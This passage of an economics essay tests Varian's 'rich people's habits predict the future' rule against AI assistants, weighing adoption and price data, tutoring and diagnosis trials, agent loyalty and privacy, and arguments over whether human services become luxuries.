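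ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, and more than 100 million of them, roughly one in twelve, paid, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put the Gemini app at 1 billion users in October. The basic versions of both are free. OpenAI introduced its Plus subscription at $20 a month in 2023 and a Pro tier at $200 a month in 2024. A household with $600 a year to spend could afford a year of Plus, at $240, but not a year of Pro, at $2,400.

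It is less clear than these totals suggest that half of American households use an AI assistant. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI from data that its own products collect, adjusted for devices it does not cover. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the share at 31.3% in the United States, behind Britain at 42.2% and 19 other economies. If each household had two adults who took up AI independently of each other, about 53% of homes would have at least one user. Couples tend to have similar habits, so the true figure is probably lower. And many of these people use a chatbot for homework or recipes, which falls short of having an assistant.

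Poorer countries are further behind. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) found that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 15.4% in the South, and that the gap was widening. Even so, that 15.4% includes a great many people who could never have employed a secretary. By the rule's 2011 lag, the poor still have until 2033 to catch up.

### Cheaper for everyone, better for some

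The availability of a free chatbot doesn't show who benefits most from AI, and writers on AI policy disagree about where falling prices will lead. The optimistic case is based on how fast prices are falling. Providers charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price per token had fallen 38% since 1 August, and Anthropic's 22%. A ten-year lag for the $60,000 assistant requires its price to fall about 37% a year, and OpenAI's price fell that much in under six weeks. A price war can't continue at that pace for long, but the rule requires only that much of a fall each year. Pichai added that Google had cut the cost of answers from its AI search to the lowest level since launch while making them more capable. People had also downloaded Google's free Gemma models, some small enough to run on a personal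 device, more than 900 million times.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to intelligence. Heavy users seem to respond to lower prices by buying more. Uber spent its whole AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, Fortune (2026) reported in June. That is $18,000 a year, or 30 times what the household in the example has to spend. Some of the advantage also can't be bought. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), frontier users have hundreds of hours of practice as well as earlier access and better tools.

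The law professor Frazier (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that rich people in affluent areas use AI more. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, he fears a country in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget. He imagines a restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas, whose free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges, while her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her. Frazier wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified provider. The money would come from either a charge on the largest AI developers or an existing telecommunications fund.

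Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. Varian forecast what people would have, so a free assistant that improves every year supports his forecast however good the expensive one becomes. The gap between the two hardly matters for planning a trip, but it matters a great deal in a dispute with a landlord, because the tenant's better software is worth less if the landlord's has improved by more. Nearly all of Frazier's strongest examples are contests of this kind, where cheaper tokens can't make both parties win.

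### Scorecard

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Reach by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars for chauffeurs | Right | On time in a few Phoenix suburbs; far too early for half of households | 14 American cities, at fares slightly above Uber's, and about one American car trip in 7,500 |
| Cleaning robots for maids | Right for floors, still open for other housework | Missed 2023 | Robot vacuums at ordinary prices; a humanoid at $20,000 |
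| Software for personal assistants | Right | Free chatbots just in time for 2023; agents about three years late | More than a billion people use chatbots; far fewer have an agent |

The assistant has spread furthest of the three. It is the only one that runs on a device most people already owned, so a billion people could start using it on their existing phones. A robotaxi company needs more cars, and permission to operate them, to serve more passengers at rush hour, and a robot maid has to be built and delivered to each home. Varian assumed the same lag in years for all three despite this difference.

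## Whether the cheap version is equivalent to a person

Varian's forecast in 2011 was that people would get "something equivalent" to what the rich have, but a billion people can have an AI assistant without getting everything an executive gets from a human one. Besides finished work, the executive gets someone who is on their side, and sometimes the rich are paying for the person's company. Tutoring and medicine are useful tests of equivalence because researchers have compared software with people in both jobs, though Varian never forecast cheap tutors or doctors.

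### Tutors and doctors

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Between two 27-question tests, each student spent an hour typing to an AI tutor, talking to a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Students with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 percentage points less than those with a human tutor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

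Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because the gap between them is very probably smaller than 4.09 points. That margin is generous, since it is about two-thirds of the whole benefit of having an AI tutor. Their data support a tighter limit of roughly 2.2 points, or a third of the benefit. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal test alone, and they did not check what students remembered months later. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the AI tutors that matched the human tutors, cost less than seven cents in computing per session, while a human tutor charges about $75 an hour. That is already a thousand times cheaper, more than the hundredfold drop in price that the $60,000 assistant needed.

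These students had joined a paid study, which gave them a reason to sit through the hour that schoolchildren may not have. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial mathematics pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away, while the others had their usual remedial lessons. The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread; a gain of 0.26 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.) Khan Academy without the AI seems to produce similar gains.

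Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations and often costs several thousand dollars a year, against $15 for Khanmigo. Compared with a $3,000 tutor, Khanmigo delivers about a quarter of the gain for 0.5% of the price, which makes it a bargain but not equivalent to a tutor. A good tutor notices that a child is stuck without waiting to be asked, and Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes the researchers' suggestion that human attention may be "the key ingredient".

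AI tutoring did better in Sierra Leone, where teachers built it into their lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini in half of their lessons, with two pupils to a device, and the rest had ordinary lessons. The Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. But teachers planned and led the Gemini lessons, and the comparison classrooms had no tutor, human or AI. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) presents the result as evidence that AI can extend teachers' reach without replacing them. Stronger pupils also gained more. Google's estimates imply an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for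 one who started one standard deviation below.

University trials of AI tools have had conflicting results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (October 2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomized trial across 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues report that scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence from Sierra Leone, but the trial did not compare these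 tools with a standard tutor.

The average measured learning gain from AI is somewhat smaller than the gain from human tutoring. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 other experiments and found a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, compared with 0.29 for structured human tutoring. The two figures come from different students and tests, so the comparison is rough.

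Software is already ahead of doctors at diagnosis, an important part of their job. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who had reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

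In a simulated case, nobody has to feel a patient's abdomen, notice that he is playing down his drinking, or persuade him to take his tablets. Published cases also have a settled diagnosis, whereas many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong, and unnecessary tests can harm them. A generalist would normally refer a baffling case to a specialist, as would a rich patient's private doctor. Still, most people can't see a panel of specialists at short notice, and a system that diagnoses better than the doctor available to them would be worth more to them than a perfect copy of that doctor.

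### Whose side the assistant is on

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, know their preferences and act faithfully on them. Someone who knows an employer's preferences well can serve the employer better, but can also do more damage if disloyal.

The rich are used to servants and staff who know who they are and what they like. Krugman argued in a 2015 column on the Apple Watch that a device could bring ordinary people similar attention by sharing information about its wearer with surrounding systems. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, replied four days later in *Why Paul Krugman Is Wrong About Wearables* that the wealthy also have power over the servants who know their secrets. Privacy matters most when the people who hold the information can use it against us.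 An employer can sack an indiscreet butler, and the butler needs a reference. The wearer of a watch has no such hold over the manufacturer or an insurance company.

Morozov made a similar charge against Google Now. A human assistant works for a wage and does not copy the employer's letters to sell their contents. A free digital assistant, he argued, exists for that purpose, and its users lose out in two ways: they hand over their data, and companies then use it to shape what they see and are offered. In his view, this reverses the relation between master and servant, because the poor work for Google by supplying it with data.

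Varian had already given his answer in the 2013 talk, where he said that digital assistants would be so useful that everyone would want one, and that the privacy scare stories of the day would seem "quaint and old-fashioned" (*Privacy is sooo… yesterday*). This has held up well as a forecast of what people would put up with. But it does not answer Stanley or Morozov, since people often accept bad terms when the alternative is to go without.

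Varian himself observed in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, a 1995 paper that O'Reilly quotes, that a computerized agent needs to know the most its owner would pay for something. A seller who learns that figure can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and capture the buyer's whole surplus, the difference between what the thing is worth to the buyer and the price. Suppose a family would pay up to $900 for flights that normally sell for $500. If the airline knows this, it can ask $899 and cut the family's surplus from $400 to $1. The danger is greatest where there are few rivals to offer a lower price, or where the company that runs the assistant also takes money from sellers.

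A faithful agent would work in the family's favour, but whether it is faithful depends on who pays for it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare thousands of offers at almost no cost and to give an occasional house buyer the bargaining power of someone who makes such deals every day. Rich people have long paid brokers and lawyers for this.

The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *On AI agents*, doubted that anyone would pay enough for AI agents, which were still mostly a promise when he wrote. He recalled that technologists had been predicting digital butlers since the early 1990s. People instead got Facebook's feed and Amazon's recommendations, which he called "digital sales associates", because companies made their money by selling things to users and keeping them on the site. He expected agents to become a luxury unless companies subsidised them, for instance by selling users'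 personal data.

Karpf underestimated how many people would subscribe. If ChatGPT's 100 million paying users each spent $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, though some plans cost less and others far more. He had mentioned $5 billion to $10 billion as the cost of training one new generation of models. But about eleven in twelve users pay nothing, and early in 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to American users on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. It says that advertisers do not influence the answers. So both of his outcomes have happened, since paying users get an agent and many of the others get advertising. A subscriber's position is closer to an employer's, because the company loses money when a dissatisfied subscriber leaves. But subscribers still have to trust what the company says about how it uses their data.

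### The work that appliances left behind

Morozov also asked why rich people hire assistants. He suspected that they want free time, and that the poor might get the gadgets without the free time. The dishwasher, one of the successes on Varian's list, is a fair test of this. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied household machines like it in *More Work for Mother* (1983).

Cowan found that household technology had replaced the housewife's helpers more than the housewife. Stoves that burned less wood, and later gas stoves, spared men and boys the work of chopping and carrying it. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, so the washing moved back into the home, and families changed their clothes more often. Shops used to deliver, but once families had cars, the housewife became an unpaid chauffeur, driving to the shops and taking the children everywhere else. Time-use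 surveys found that full-time American housewives worked about as many hours in the 1960s as in the 1920s.

Cowan estimated that a housewife of 1950, with household appliances, could produce alone the health and cleanliness for which her counterpart of 1850 had needed three or four servants. This was a gain for families that had never had servants. But servants had also given the rich woman of 1850 free time, which the appliances did not. Under Varian's rule, this still counts as a success. Software that drafts a letter but leaves someone to explain the task and check the result has the same shortcoming on a smaller scale, as does an AI tutor that waits for a struggling pupil to ask the right question.

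### When buyers want a person

Buyers value some services partly because a person provides them, so no machine can be equivalent, however well it performs. Economists call these goods human-intrinsic. For example, many people would pay more to hear a violinist than a robot, even if the robot played every note of a concerto correctly.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, thinks that such goods will take a growing share of spending as AI makes everything else cheap. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and went back to hiring more baristas per shop. He also notes that the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth in 2022, but that the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education, and that billionaires buy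 handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

Imas uses Varian's method but reaches the opposite conclusion. Varian saw that the rich had servants and predicted that everyone else would get machines. Imas predicts more work for people, because the rich still pay for people when machines are available. What the rich buy isn't enough to show which of them is right, because it doesn't show how much of a teacher's or a waiter's value comes from being human. School fees, for example, also pay for buildings and classmates. Imas has some experimental evidence from auctions of art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, and of an AI-generated one by 21%. But that premium depends on other people not having the print, so it can't spread to everyone.

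Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gives the case for Imas's view in its simplest form before arguing against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so this consumer has no great love of the human touch. But the supply of people is fixed, say at L = 1, while K keeps growing. If prices follow the value of the last unit consumed, human services take about 9% of spending when K is 1, about 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then another doubling of machine-made goods is worth almost nothing, and people spend their money on one another.

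Trammell argues that the formula is flawed because machines do not keep producing the same things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that songs would eventually take all spending, since people can want only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers because people invented cars and telephones. Although nobody else can make original Coca-Cola, its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth because other firms kept launching new drinks. Human services also take time to enjoy, and that time becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Trammell expects that rich passengers who prefer a Waymo would not take an Uber even if it were free. Waymo's fares slightly support this view, because many passengers already pay more for a car without a driver.

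Imas answers that performers are too narrow an example. Teaching, care, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also argues that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households could afford only the cheaper version. He claims only that labor's share of total income will remain substantial, not that it will rise. That weaker claim is easier to believe, but Trammell's objection is more damaging to the inference from what the rich buy. Today's billionaires cannot buy goods that nobody has invented, so we can't tell from their spending whether they would prefer those goods to a personal chef.

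The cheap version may also reach people who did not choose it. A few days after McAfee named the rule, J. Francis Reid argued in a letter to the *Financial Times* that one could also forecast the future from the middle class's growing exposure to what the poor experience today. The paper's headline called this a "depressing corollary". AI tutoring gives his idea some support. The Tennessee program was for pupils who had fallen behind, and Google ran its trial in Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, while rich families can still hire a person. The software in Sierra Leone was used in addition to a teacher. If a middle-income school bought it in order to employ fewer teachers, its pupils' schooling would become more like what poor pupils get today, and judging by the Tennessee program, many of them would not use the software.
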